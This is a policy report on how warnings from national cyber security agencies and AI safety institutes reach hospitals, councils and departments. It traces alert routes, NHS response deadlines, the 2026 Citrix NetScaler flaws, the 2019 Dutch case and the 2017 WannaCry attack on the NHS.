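# How advice from national AI safety and cyber security agencies reaches hospitals, councils and government departments

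## Who gives the advice, and who has to act on it?

National cyber security agencies and AI safety institutes are government organisations that study technical dangers and advise others about them. A cyber security agency warns people about attacks already under way and about vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its settings that an attacker can use. An AI safety institute tests advanced AI models, especially frontier models (the most capable of their time), and studies their risks. Public bodies are among those who need the advice. They are organisations that deliver public services or government functions, and in this report they are mainly hospitals, local councils and government departments.

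The agencies that give the advice do not run the hospitals, councils and departments that receive it. An agency's staff can publish a warning soon after they learn of a vulnerability, but only a hospital's own technicians or contractors can install the patch, the software update that removes the flaw. This work is called remediation, and it can also mean changing a setting or disconnecting the machine.

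Successful attacks disrupt public services as well as computers. In 2024 an attack on Synnovis, a company that tests blood for London hospitals, halted testing and forced surgeons to cancel operations. Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, has cut council social workers off from information about the vulnerable people they look after. Both cases appear in the *Government Cyber Action Plan*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the British ministry for digital government, published in January 2026.

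### The advisers

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the country's technical authority on cyber security and part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It cannot give orders, and the introduction to its *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* states that it has "no regulatory responsibilities". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, lists the NCSC's legal duties under the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, the UK's cyber law for essential services: monitoring incidents, sending out early warnings and alerts, analysing risks and helping regulators with technical questions.

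In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, does similar work but can also issue binding directives to federal civilian departments. Those directives do not apply to hospitals or state and local governments, which get CISA's advice and may ignore it. The Netherlands and Ireland each have a National Cyber Security Centre, Australia has the Australian Cyber Security Centre, and Germany has the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The BSI also supervises operators of critical infrastructure, so the division between adviser and regulator varies by country.

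The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, but it has no power to give orders to anyone. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Ministers ruled out a regulatory role from the start, and DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute does not certify AI systems as safe or decide whether companies may release them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it cannot make companies hand over their models for testing, so it depends on their goodwill for access. Its US counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models and works on standards for measuring them, but cannot give orders to public bodies either.

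The two kinds of adviser write for different people. The AI Security Institute says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and in November 2026 its directors published a letter to the Prime Minister. Its intended readers are ministers, officials and researchers. A hospital's IT manager may learn something from its findings, but the NCSC has the legal duty to warn. Ministers seem to have expected the two to work together. When they shifted the institute's focus to security, they told the UK Parliament that it would build on the NCSC's expertise.

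### What they send

An alert is an urgent notice about a specific vulnerability or attack, with advice on how to respond. In 2026, for example, the NCSC urged UK organisations to act immediately on a security problem in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites.

Guidance is standing advice on good practice, with no legal force of its own. The Cyber Assessment Framework is guidance that sets out 14 principles of cyber security, with indicators of good practice that an organisation can use to judge how well it meets them.

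A binding directive is an instruction that a law or formal rule obliges the recipient to carry out by a deadline. In November 2021 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which gave federal civilian agencies deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities that attackers were already using.

A direct notification is a warning to one organisation about a vulnerability in its own systems. For example, the cross-government Vulnerability Monitoring Service scans public bodies' systems for weaknesses so that the body concerned can fix them (UK government, *Government cuts cyber attack fix times*, 2026).

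The same document can be optional for one organisation and compulsory for another, so the boundary between guidance and orders is less firm than these definitions suggest. The clearest case is the Cyber Assessment Framework, which the NCSC wrote partly as a tool for regulators. The NCSC tells organisations to ask their own regulator whether they have to use it. But government departments and the national agencies they sponsor must meet the framework's outcomes for their critical systems, according to *Cyber security and resilience* (2025), a guide from the National Audit Office (the UK's public spending watchdog).

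The framework reaches the health service by a different route. NHS bodies complete an annual self-assessment, the Data Security and Protection Toolkit, and send it to NHS England. *Information Governance* (Gillingwater, 2025), a paper for the Integrated Care Board that plans and pays for NHS care in Humber and North Yorkshire, explained that the toolkit had just adopted the NCSC's framework as its basis. Hospital managers therefore meet the framework as a form to fill in for the NHS, so the NCSC's lack of authority hardly matters.

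Protective DNS, an NCSC service that stops computers from connecting to internet addresses the NCSC knows to be malicious, is also mandatory for departments and optional for other public bodies.

The UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities*, updated in March 2026, acknowledges that, at least until this year's legislation, ministers had no legal power to direct the affected organisations to act if hostile hackers got into essential services. The NIS rules cover health, among other sectors. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create such a power for threats to national security. The Bill was still before Parliament in late November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

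### Who has to act

The permanent secretary, a government department's most senior official, is also its accounting officer. The Government Cyber Action Plan makes accounting officers personally accountable for their department's cyber risk. It requires each of them to appoint a board member who understands cyber security, a chief information security officer with authority over security across the organisation, and a chief digital and information officer who runs the technology. The department also answers for the agencies it sponsors and, in many cases, for a whole sector of public life. A department in this second role is called a "lead government department".

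A hospital trust is an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals. Its chief executive and board are responsible for its security, and they answer to the Department of Health and Social Care as lead department for the sector. DSIT distinguished the trust's accountability for itself from the department's accountability for the security of the whole sector. If one trust leaves a server unpatched, its managers are responsible for the failure, but if half the trusts in England do so, the department is accountable as well.

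A council has the same formal position but more independence. Elected councillors set its budget, its chief executive leads the staff, and both answer to local voters before central government. The ministry responsible for local government is accountable for security across the sector, but each council makes its own security decisions. In the Action Plan, DSIT told lead departments to develop ways to make standards compulsory and to audit whether organisations meet them, which suggests that these arrangements were incomplete in January 2026.

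Organisations remain responsible for the work they outsource. A council that pays a company to host its website still has to make sure that the company deals with the PHP alert, through the contract or by asking. Outsourcing also adds another organisation to the chain, which may never have seen the alert.

On paper, then, whoever runs an organisation owns its cyber risk, but the NAO reported that departments still struggled to understand what each of government's cyber organisations was supposed to do. DSIT conceded that responsibilities for cyber risk were "unclear at all levels of government". Its remedy was stronger central management. DSIT's permanent secretary would own the risks too big for any single organisation, and a new Government Cyber Unit would manage them from day to day. The unit includes the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC co-sponsors and which organises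 the response to threats across government.

Six months later the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office and the Government Digital Service went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The cyber security policy team also moved to DCMS, according to the department's September newsletter (DCMS, 2026). The NCSC stayed in GCHQ. The duties of trusts and councils did not change, but the risk owner named in the Action Plan is the head of DSIT, which no longer exists.

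### Why the adviser stands outside

The people who know most about an attack have no authority over those who must defend against it, partly because the defenders know things the experts don't. An NCSC analyst knows how attackers use a flaw, but the hospital's staff know whether the affected server runs a staff newsletter or the system that matches blood samples to patients, and what would happen on the wards if somebody restarted it at noon. Deciding when to patch requires both kinds of knowledge, and only the hospital can weigh the effects on its own services.

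There are far more public bodies than the NCSC could supervise one by one. According to its *Public sector* page, it offers direct relationships and tailored help where the impact has national significance. Most small councils can expect to rely on what it publishes for everyone.

The adviser also does not pay for the changes. Under GovAssure, the government's programme for checking departments' critical systems, an independent assessor reviews the evidence, and the result is a plan of improvements. The department must fund these from its own resources, as the NAO notes, so they compete with its other priorities. The Action Plan brought more than £210 million of central investment, but DSIT said that the new unit would serve departments first and that it expected departments to support their own sectors or sponsor help for them.

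There is also a plausible case for keeping advice separate from punishment, because managers who have just discovered an intruder may call an adviser sooner than an inspector who can fine them. The separation is not complete, however. The ICO notes that the NIS rules require the NCSC to cooperate with regulators when they take enforcement action.

An adviser that does not manage, fund or inspect a hospital cannot insist that the hospital treat a warning as its top priority, and has no automatic way to learn what the hospital did about it. Somebody else has to ask the hospital, and it is not always clear who.

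### Five steps from warning to protection

Advice works only if somebody issues it, the right people at the public body receive it, they judge correctly whether it is relevant to them, they carry it out, and somebody confirms that they have done so.

The PHP alert is an example of how many steps it takes for advice to protect a hospital. First, the NCSC has to learn of the flaw and publish a notice that tells people what to do. The notice then has to reach someone with the authority to act, not the inbox of someone who has left. That person has to find out whether the hospital uses PHP, on which machines and in which versions, including machines that a supplier looks after. This is hard without a good inventory, and DSIT reported that the first year of GovAssure reviews found widespread weakness in this area among departments. Next, a technician has to apply the patch, or protect the server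 another way if it can't be patched. Finally, someone has to check that the patch took effect on every affected machine and report this to whoever oversees the hospital.

Losses compound across the steps, so most advice can fail to get through even when no single step looks especially bad. If every step succeeded 80% of the time (an invented figure, used only for illustration), 100 occasions that call for a warning would produce 80 warnings. The right people would receive 64 of those, judge 51 correctly and carry out 41. Somebody would confirm 33, or about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

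The 80% here is the success rate at each step among the cases that passed the step before, so multiplying the rates gives the exact result. If it meant 80% of all cases at every step, the result would depend on whether the same cases failed each time. If the same badly run fifth of organisations failed at every step, 80% of the advice would get through. This is a real possibility, because a council with no inventory may well have nobody reading alerts either.

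Confirmation also differs from the other steps because a hospital that patches its servers and tells nobody is just as safe as one that files a report. In the illustration, 41 cases end in protection, but nobody has checked eight of them. The people who have to decide where to send help therefore don't know that those eight are protected.

If all five steps succeed 80% of the time, improving each one a little does more than perfecting one. Raising all five to 90% lifts the share of advice that gets through from 33% to 59%, while raising one to 100% lifts it to 41%. For 80% of advice to get through, each step would have to succeed about 96% of the time. But a total of one third can also come from four perfect steps and one that fails two times in three, in which case only work on that step would help.

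## By what routes does a warning travel, and who is left out?

On Sunday 27 September 2026 the British, American and Dutch cyber security agencies published urgent notices about Citrix NetScaler, equipment that sits at the edge of an organisation's network and controls who may connect from outside. A doctor checking test results from home may connect through one, and so may a patient opening an online record. In *Exploitation of vulnerabilities affecting Citrix NetScaler ADC and Citrix NetScaler Gateway*, Britain's NCSC urged UK organisations to deal promptly with a group of vulnerabilities, two of which attackers were already using.

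The NCSC's notice was the same for everybody, but what happens after such a notice depends on who employs the technician. An English hospital, a government department and a council hear about a flaw from different people and must respond to them in different ways.

### How the news got out

The two vulnerabilities under attack, both rated 9.5 out of 10 for severity, let an intruder run code on a NetScaler from anywhere on the internet. Kapko (2026), in *Citrix patches actively exploited NetScaler zero-days after a weekend of unofficial warnings*, reported that one of them affected every NetScaler in its default configuration, so most owners could tell they were at risk without checking their settings.

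Attackers began breaking in at least three weeks before Citrix released its fixes on 27 September. *Assume compromise* (Whittaker, 2026) reported that Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, had found dozens of hacked organisations in North America and Europe, some of them in government, with intrusions going back to early September. *Mass exploitation of Citrix NetScaler* (Jones, 2026) put the first attacks even earlier, more than a month before the end of September.

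Emergency response teams, insurers and researchers warned their own clients and colleagues before the official notices came out, during the nearly two days between the first rumours and Citrix's confirmation. The insurer Coalition contacted customers without confirmation from Citrix or CISA. On the Saturday several security companies, offering no evidence, told customers to take their NetScalers offline, according to Greig (2026) in *US, UK warn of exploited Citrix NetScaler zero-day bugs*.

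A hospital with a well-connected insurer could have heard a day early, while another with the same equipment heard nothing until Sunday. The value of the early message is less clear. Switching off a NetScaler locks out remote staff, and a manager who does that on a rumour has to justify it if the rumour was false. Ben Harris, who runs the security company watchTowr, told Kapko that Citrix could have confirmed the attacks and given defensive advice without helping the attackers. This seems right, since an owner can unplug a machine without knowing how the flaw works.

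CISA issued its alert only after Citrix had made a public statement. Waiting for the manufacturer lowers an agency's risk of being wrong in public, but it lets organisations with the best contacts learn of the problem before others do.

### A hospital has to reply

Cyber security staff at NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, write their own alerts for the NHS, so hospitals don't have to find the NCSC's notice for themselves. These alerts had covered NetScaler flaws several times in the fifteen months before September. For the most serious threats, the staff issue a "high severity" alert through a web service described in NHS England's *Respond to an NHS cyber alert*. The service replaced CareCERT Collect in 2020 and has its origins in the CareCERT alerts that hospitals received before the WannaCry attack of 2017.

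A high severity alert goes by email to the NHS mailbox of everyone at the trust who has an account on the service. Account holders can also ask for text messages, or for copies to another email address. An administrator can add recipients who have no account, such as a manager on call. These options matter on a Sunday, when an email to a work mailbox may sit unread until the next morning, but they work only if somebody has signed in and set them up beforehand.

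The trust then has 48 hours from issue to acknowledge the alert and 14 days to complete its response. Those deadlines would fall on Tuesday 29 September and Sunday 11 October if counted from the day of the NCSC's notice. NHS England contacts organisations that miss either deadline.

An acknowledgement only shows that somebody has seen the alert. The next step, under NHS England's *Guidance for responding to an NHS cyber alert*, is to state whether the alert applies to the organisation. The September flaw affected the default configuration, so this was easy for anyone who knew they had a NetScaler. But one of the flaws in an NHS England alert earlier in 2026 could only be exploited if the NetScaler also acted as an identity provider, confirming users' identities when they logged in to other systems. Two hospitals with identical machines could therefore have correctly given opposite answers.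 A 2025 NHS England alert also covered some installations of another Citrix product, Secure Private Access, because they contained NetScalers. A technician searching an equipment list for "NetScaler" might have missed those installations.

If the alert does not apply, the trust picks a reason from a list and need do nothing more. If it does, the responder describes the work under way, gives the number of affected systems if known, lists any obstacles, and sets a target date. The first progress update is due three days after the acknowledgement. Every account holder at the trust gets a reminder on the day an update is due, and further reminders if no update arrives.

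Some systems can't be fixed in two weeks. A supplier may have to approve the patch, or the machine may be too old to take it. The trust must then formally accept the remaining risk. NHS England asks for the name, job title and email address of the person who accepted it, the date of acceptance, the protections in place meanwhile, and the plan for reducing the risk later. The trust must then keep trying and reporting. A response can end as "complete" or, if neither a patch nor any other protection was possible, as "not able to implement".

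This arrangement is much better than a mailing list, mainly because it shows who has not responded. Officials with an auditor's account can download the latest answers for every organisation in their region, along with a list of overdue ones. But trusts write these answers themselves. A technician who patches three NetScalers and forgets a fourth will enter "complete" in good faith, and nothing in the procedure as NHS England describes it would show the mistake.

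The overdue list also has a gap. It contains organisations that have not acknowledged an alert or did not give an update on the date they had promised, but the responder chooses that date and can move it. A trust that keeps posting punctual updates about slow work would stay off the list, although it should still get a call from NHS England once the 14 days are up.

Fourteen days is also a long time for a flaw of this kind. The NCSC's general guidance on managing vulnerabilities recommends updating internet-facing software within five days, and CISA gave American federal agencies until Wednesday 30 September, three days after its notice. A trust that took all 14 days to patch the September flaws would have been open to attack for about five weeks, including the three before a patch existed. NHS England tells trusts in its own alerts to patch such equipment as soon as possible, and the 14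 days are best read as the point when officials start asking questions.

A hospital that has just finished responding to one warning may also have to start the whole process again. *US, Australia warn of latest Citrix vulnerability after NetScaler advisory* (Greig, 2026) reports that on the Friday after the first notices, customers began reporting attacks on fully patched NetScalers. Citrix traced the attacks to a separate flaw that let attackers crash the machines, and published an advisory on the Saturday evening.

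### Alerts that not everyone may read

Since March 2024 every NHS alert has carried a colour rating that limits who may receive it. The ratings come from the traffic light protocol, which security teams use internationally. NHS England publishes "clear" alerts on its public website. Staff may share "green" alerts with suppliers and closed professional groups, but not publicly. An "amber" alert, which may contain details of a hospital's exposure or of a targeted attack, may be shared only within the organisation and with suppliers who need to know. Under the strictest rating, "amber+strict", staff may share the alert only within the organisation, unless the source explicitly allows them to pass it to suppliers.

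There are good reasons to restrict who can read an amber+strict alert. A list of hospitals with an unpatched gateway, for example, would be very useful to a criminal. But many trusts pay a company to run their networks, so the person who could act on the alert may work for a firm that is not allowed to read it. The trust's own staff would then have to ask for permission to share it, or give the firm a specific instruction ("take this server offline tonight") without saying why. Both take time, and the second requires the trust to still employ someone who understands the alert well enough to write the instruction.

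Organisations outside the service get less. NHS England lists the organisations that must respond to alerts and tells the rest that they need not register. It suggests they subscribe to an RSS feed, a public stream of new alerts that readers must set up and remember to check. The feed requires no acknowledgement and triggers no follow-up. Since it follows the public alerts page, its subscribers presumably never see the restricted alerts.

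NHS England says it especially wants to hear from private providers and out-of-hours services that might benefit from joining its list, so its staff evidently know that the list covers these services poorly. Patients cannot tell whether the out-of-hours service they call is on it.

### A department is both recipient and relay

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre sits between the NCSC and central government departments. Ministers promised it in the 2022 government cyber security strategy, arguing that departments facing the same attackers should "defend as one" instead of each working out a response alone. The NCSC assesses a flaw technically, and the centre's job is to bring together what departments know, see which of them have the affected equipment, and organise a common response when several are in trouble. It can find out some of this itself, because government now scans its own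 public websites centrally for weaknesses.

Inside the department the warning goes to the security team, and from there to whoever runs the equipment, often a contractor.

If a department's NetScaler stays unpatched after an alert, the centre can ring the chief information security officer, and then the accounting officer, who is personally accountable under the Action Plan. This is an improvement on a shared inbox, but it is still loosely specified compared with the NHS service. The plan covers who is accountable in much more detail than how many hours they have to reply to an individual alert.

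Departments also pass warnings on to the agencies they sponsor and, if they are lead departments, to a whole sector. Lead departments have very different means of doing this. The Department of Health and Social Care has NHS England's service, with its list of organisations and its deadlines. The ministry responsible for local government has no comparable system for reaching the several hundred independent councils in England. Knowing that a department has the duty to warn a sector therefore gives little idea of whether a warning will get through.

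DSIT decided that the new Government Cyber Unit, the centre's parent, would serve departments first. That is defensible when money is short, since departments run some of the largest systems in the country. But it means that the centre gives its closest attention to the best-staffed recipients, and that a small council is two steps away from it.

### A council hears from several people and answers to none of them

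Warnings can reach councils by several routes. The NCSC publishes its alerts openly and emails them to subscribers. It also runs Early Warning, a free service that tells members about signs of trouble on their own networks once they have registered their internet addresses. Security staff from neighbouring councils swap alerts and discuss their responses in regional groups called Warning, Advice and Reporting Points. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, runs a cyber security programme and circulates advice. The local government ministry has its own cyber team, which supports councils and can contact them directly in an emergency.

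These overlaps help news of a serious flaw get through. If the NCSC emails someone who has left their job, a colleague in the next county may mention the problem on a group call. The regional groups can also put a technician in touch with another who tried the patch yesterday on the same kind of machine and can say what it broke, which probably no agency can do.

They help much less with confirmation, the last of the five steps. A council that received the NetScaler notice four times did not have to reply to any of the senders. The NIS rules, which give regulators power over hospitals, do not list local government among their sectors. The ministry can ask councils about their progress, and many will answer, but they are accountable to their own voters and do not have to reply. A trust that ignores an alert appears on a list within two days, but officials in Whitehall may be unable to tell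 a council that ignored the same alert from one that patched its servers.

The weakest councils are the least likely to use the voluntary routes. Subscribing, registering addresses and joining a regional group each take an hour or two, and the councils that most need help have the fewest staff to do it. A large city will have a security team that belongs to all of these networks, while a small district may rely on a few technicians who also repair laptops, or on an outside company whose contract does not mention NCSC alerts. Membership figures for any of the schemes would make the sector look better protected than it is, because the councils that join are likely to be those already attentive to security.

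A compulsory reply to warnings would cost little compared with the systems it protects. It would give the same few technicians another form to fill in when they can least spare the time, and a council without an inventory of its systems could only guess at the answers. But even a guess, which the ministry does not get at present, would tell it where to send help.

### The Dutch warning of December 2019

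No law stops the NCSC from warning a council. The national agency in the Netherlands believed for years that Dutch law prevented it from warning most organisations directly, and the consequences became clear with an earlier NetScaler flaw.

On 17 December 2019 Citrix disclosed the flaw. It had no patch ready, so it offered temporary changes of settings that were supposed to block attacks in the meantime. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre directly alerted only national government and "vital" operators, such as energy and water companies, whose failure would disrupt the country. The Dutch Safety Board, an independent accident investigator, summarises its 2021 inquiry in *Fundamental intervention is needed to ensure Dutch digital safety and security*. It reports that thousands of organisations used the software, and that attackers got into some systems before the owners could learn of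 the danger and apply the measures.

Working attack code appeared online around 10 January. In the middle of the month the Medisch Centrum Leeuwarden, a large hospital in the north, cut its data traffic with the outside world after an attempted break-in. Citrix then acknowledged that the temporary measures failed on some versions, and the Dutch centre advised organisations to consider switching the equipment off. Ministries and many councils did so, which left civil servants unable to work from home. The first patches arrived on 19 January, more than a month after the disclosure.

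Anyone could read the Dutch centre's public advisories during those weeks, but most organisations did not get a message addressed to them. Direct messages were more useful than the advisories, because by January outsiders could see who was exposed. Researchers scanning the internet found NetScalers that still lacked the temporary measures, and the security firm Bad Packets counted 713 of them in the Netherlands. An agency can use such a list to contact the exposed organisations directly.

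The Dutch network security law of 2018 gave the centre the task of helping national government and vital operators. An internet address can identify an organisation or even a person, so the centre treated lists of vulnerable addresses as data that it could pass only to recipients the law provided for. Hospitals and councils were in neither group, but both had sector response teams that could pass warnings on, Z-CERT for health care and the IBD for councils. This left them better placed than most private firms. A company that supplied software to ten councils might have had no such team. Volunteers from the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group of security researchers, scanned for exposed machines and contacted the owners themselves.

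The Safety Board wrote that the centre alerted the bodies "for which it considers itself responsible" and "sees no legal mandate for itself" beyond them. This wording leaves open how much of the limit lay in the law and how much in the centre's reading of it. A cautious lawyer could defend that reading, since a public agency that shares data without authority may itself be breaking the law, but the harm from staying silent was large and easy to foresee. The Board wanted the government to identify threats centrally and warn all potential victims quickly and directly, with a sufficient mandate and legal safeguards.

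The Board's other recommendations went beyond warnings. It put the first responsibility on manufacturers, who in its view flooded customers with patches without solving the underlying problems, and it asked for software quality requirements at European level. It noted that buyers have no independent way to judge how secure a product is. It also proposed that the government oversee digital security somewhat as it oversees public spending, with one official and one central service that could intervene and would answer for the outcome, and that larger organisations be legally accountable for how they manage their security.

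At the time of the inquiry, about two years after the disclosure, attackers still had access to systems and data in some of the organisations that had not been warned in time. A late warning can lead an organisation to fix the flaw, but an attacker who got in earlier may have set up another way in.

### What the Dutch changed

Parliament amended the law so that, from the end of 2022, the centre could share information about threats and vulnerable systems with a wider set of intermediary organisations. It could also directly contact an organisation outside its usual circle if no intermediary covered that organisation and the consequences might be serious. A separate act of the same year let the Digital Trust Center, then part of the economic affairs ministry, warn individual companies about their own systems. The two centres merged at the beginning of 2026, which brought the Netherlands closer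 to the single central service that the Safety Board had asked for.

Darroch (2026) reported in *Hospitals block access to patients' records after cyber threat* that this time, in response to the NetScaler flaws of September 2026, the Dutch centre advised hospitals to disconnect their Citrix systems from the internet. Z-CERT also sent alerts. At least three hospitals, in Breda, Tilburg and Leeuwarden, reported problems with patient access over the weekend. Doctors could still open the records but patients could not. The Leeuwarden hospital was the Frisius MC, which had absorbed the Medisch Centrum Leeuwarden. It said it had blocked access as a precaution because of the two agencies' alerts, and its systems were running again by Sunday.

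In 2020 that hospital cut its connections after somebody tried to break in, and in 2026 it did so because of a warning. This comparison doesn't clearly show that the new law made the difference. Citrix had a patch ready on the day of the 2026 notices, so hospitals only had to stay offline for a weekend, and owners agree more readily to an outage they expect to be short. Health care also had Z-CERT in both years. Managers who remembered January 2020 perhaps needed less persuading.

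The Dutch centre confirmed at least two cases in which attackers had used the flaws but could not say what the attackers had done, according to *Minstens twee keer misbruik gemaakt van problemen bij Citrix* (2026), a report on the Dutch health care news site Skipr. The flaws had been in use since early September, so the warning on the 27th came too late for some owners, however many people received it.

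Before that, too, organisations on the privileged list could still be hacked. In 2025 hackers got into the Dutch public prosecution service through a Citrix flaw, and the service restricted access to its systems for two months. It is part of national government, which the centre had always been entitled to warn.

### American states and counties lose a free service

In the United States, who gets a direct warning has lately depended on money. Public bodies not covered by CISA's orders, from state governments to school districts and county hospitals, received warnings mainly through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC). The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs it, and federal money kept most of its services free for about two decades. Its members, who numbered more than 18,000 by 2025, received alerts and could call on a 24-hour operations centre and on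 specialists who helped with incidents.

CISA cut about $10 million from this funding in March 2025, arguing that it was removing duplication, and let the rest of the agreement end on 30 September. MS-ISAC continued by charging its members. To replace the agreement, CISA offered state and local governments access to grants, free tools such as vulnerability scanning, and advice from its regional staff.

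The argument about duplication has some merit. CISA publishes its alerts for anyone to read, so the NetScaler notice of September 2026 was as available to a county clerk in Kansas as to a federal department. A free scan that finds a county's exposed server may do more good than another bulletin. Some local governments can also share the cost of membership or get it through their state.

But a website is a poor substitute for the free centre's staff, who sorted notices for people running small public networks and answered the phone when one of them didn't understand what to do. Since late 2021, by Kapko's count, CISA has added 26 vulnerabilities in Citrix products alone to its list of those known to be under attack, five of them in the first nine months of 2026. Even a modest fee falls hardest on the governments with the smallest budgets, and the harm from leaving stays hidden until an attack.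 CISA's regional advisers can fill part of the gap, but each covers a large territory and a county has to know that they exist.

On the weekend of 27 September, almost exactly a year after the federal money stopped, CISA told federal agencies to patch their NetScalers by Wednesday and look for signs of intrusion. It urged everyone else to review Citrix's advice. A county hospital with the same machine had no deadline and nobody to report to, and if it had let its MS-ISAC membership lapse, it may have had nobody to ring either.

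## Why did warnings not protect the NHS from WannaCry in 2017?

On 12 May 2017 a ransomware program called WannaCry spread around the world and locked computers in hospitals across England. NHS Digital, then the health service's national IT body, had twice told trusts to install the patch that would have stopped it. Trusts did not have to reply, because NHS England's alert service, with its 48-hour and 14-day deadlines, did not yet exist. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2018) is the fullest account of what went wrong.

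### Three years of warnings

In 2014 the Department of Health and the Cabinet Office wrote to trusts about Windows XP, an operating system that Microsoft had stopped supporting. They offered help with security until April 2015 and told trusts to have "robust plans" for moving off XP by then. Many trusts moved, but slowly. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Sir Chris Wormald, the Department's permanent secretary, said that XP ran on about 18% of NHS systems in 2015 and 4.7% at the time of the attack.

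In July 2016, the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' data, and the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals, gave the Department a broader warning that cyber attacks could cut clinicians off from patient records. They wanted every health organisation to show evidence that it was improving its security. The Department had work under way, but it did not publish its formal response until July 2017, two months after WannaCry.

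On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the part of Windows that computers use to share files. NHS Digital's CareCERT team sent two alerts asking trusts to apply it. The National Audit Office dates them to 17 March and 28 April, while *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018) gives 16 March and 25 April. William Smart, the chief information officer for health and social care in England, writes that the second alert followed intelligence from BT, which ran the health service's national network, about a specific threat.

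Trusts therefore had eight weeks between the first alert and the attack, and a little over two weeks after the second alert, or exactly two by the auditors' dates. Under today's service, a 14-day deadline on the first alert would have passed six weeks before the attack, and one on the second would have fallen on the day of the attack.

A patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, but Rob Shaw, NHS Digital's deputy chief executive, told the Public Accounts Committee that it was a "zero-day attack" because nobody had exploited the flaw before. The term normally means that attackers strike before a patch exists, as they did with NetScaler in 2026.

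### What the attack did

WannaCry encrypted files and demanded payment in Bitcoin. Smart concluded that it probably got in through file-sharing connections left open to the internet, not through phishing emails as many people first assumed. It then copied itself from one vulnerable computer to the next without anybody clicking on anything. N3, the broadband network that joined all NHS sites, let it spread between organisations.

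Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to contact a particular web domain, and it stopped if it got an answer. A security researcher activated this "kill switch" on the Friday evening, which stopped WannaCry from locking devices.

The National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 trusts. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of them, including 25 acute trusts, which run general hospitals. The other 46 reported disruption but no infection, though some did have a few infected devices. WannaCry also infected 603 other organisations, including 595 GP practices. These totals depend on what organisations told national bodies, and the auditors revised their first count of 81 trusts after four trusts disputed how they had been classified.

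Staff at infected trusts could not open records or send test results to GPs. The attack hit 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the NHS total, and technicians disconnected others to protect them. Five trusts, in London, Essex, Hertfordshire, Hampshire and Cumbria, sent emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and used the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments to estimate a total of about 19,000. At least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer. No NHS organisation paid the ransom and no trust reported harm to a patient.

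*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used hospital records, rather than trusts' own reports, to compare infected trusts with uninfected ones. It found about 6% fewer admissions a day at infected trusts during the week of the attack and about 13,500 extra cancellations of outpatient appointments, and valued the lost activity at £5.9 million. Deaths in emergency departments did not rise, but the paper calls this a crude measure of harm, and it would miss late cancer diagnoses.

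The Department's estimate was far higher, at £19 million in lost output and £73 million for IT work to recover data and restore systems. Most of the difference is the IT work, which the researchers left out.

### Most of the infected machines could have taken the patch

According to NHS Digital, most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, although press coverage at the time focused on Windows XP. More than 90% of NHS devices used Windows 7, and about 5% used XP. *Building Cyber Security Resilience Across the NHS* (Barnes, 2021), a presentation by an official in the NHS cyber security team, makes the same point: "This wasn't about Windows XP". The 2014 letter had therefore addressed the smaller problem, and trusts that had done everything it asked could still be infected if they had not patched Windows 7.

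Smart wrote that none of the 80 affected organisations had applied the patch, but the evidence he cites covers only the infected ones. NHS Digital said these all had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems, which could also be true of a trust that had patched most of its computers. If technicians patched 99% of 10,000 computers, 100 would still be vulnerable to WannaCry. It is unclear how many of the infected trusts had ignored the alerts and how many had not finished patching.

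Over half of local NHS organisations told Smart's review that they had delayed patching because they feared the effect of downtime on clinical services. Smart, who had run IT at the Royal Free, a London trust with more than 10,000 PCs and other devices, told the Public Accounts Committee that a hospital has to check that an update won't disrupt the clinical software on the same machine. According to an Open University course text, many trusts preferred a security risk to a clinical one, health professionals could not always understand NHS Digital's terminology, and replies to their queries came slowly.

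These fears justify testing a patch before installing it on a ward, but they do not explain an eight-week delay on office computers. They also do not account for the downtime an attack causes, which in May 2017 came without notice and affected many systems at once.

GP practices had a further difficulty because outside IT suppliers or NHS support units usually looked after their computers. By the Sunday evening, after two days of emergency work, 3,486 practices (44%) had the necessary patches. The rest were still waiting two months after Microsoft released the patch.

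### Scanners that only the supplier could update

Some MRI scanners and blood-testing machines had Windows XP built in. The manufacturers generally managed this software, and hospital technicians couldn't update it. NHS England and NHS Digital told the National Audit Office that the manufacturers' support was often poor. Simon Stevens, then chief executive of NHS England, told MPs that even newly installed equipment often contained XP.

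Hospitals could still have protected these machines by separating them from the rest of the network, although staff might then have had to carry results by hand. Many had not done so, and Smart said some organisations' networks were completely unsegmented, so everything connected to everything else. A patient's scan could also be unavailable even when the scanner worked, because the computer that displayed the images was infected or because technicians had disconnected it.

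Firewalls offered protection even to organisations that had not patched. A firewall controls which traffic may enter a network, and one that blocked file-sharing traffic from outside would have kept WannaCry out. The National Audit Office points to firewalls facing the internet, and Smart to those facing N3, over which an infected hospital could pass the program to others. Changing a firewall rule does not usually require restarting ward computers, so worries about clinical downtime are a weaker excuse for leaving the rules unchanged than for not patching.

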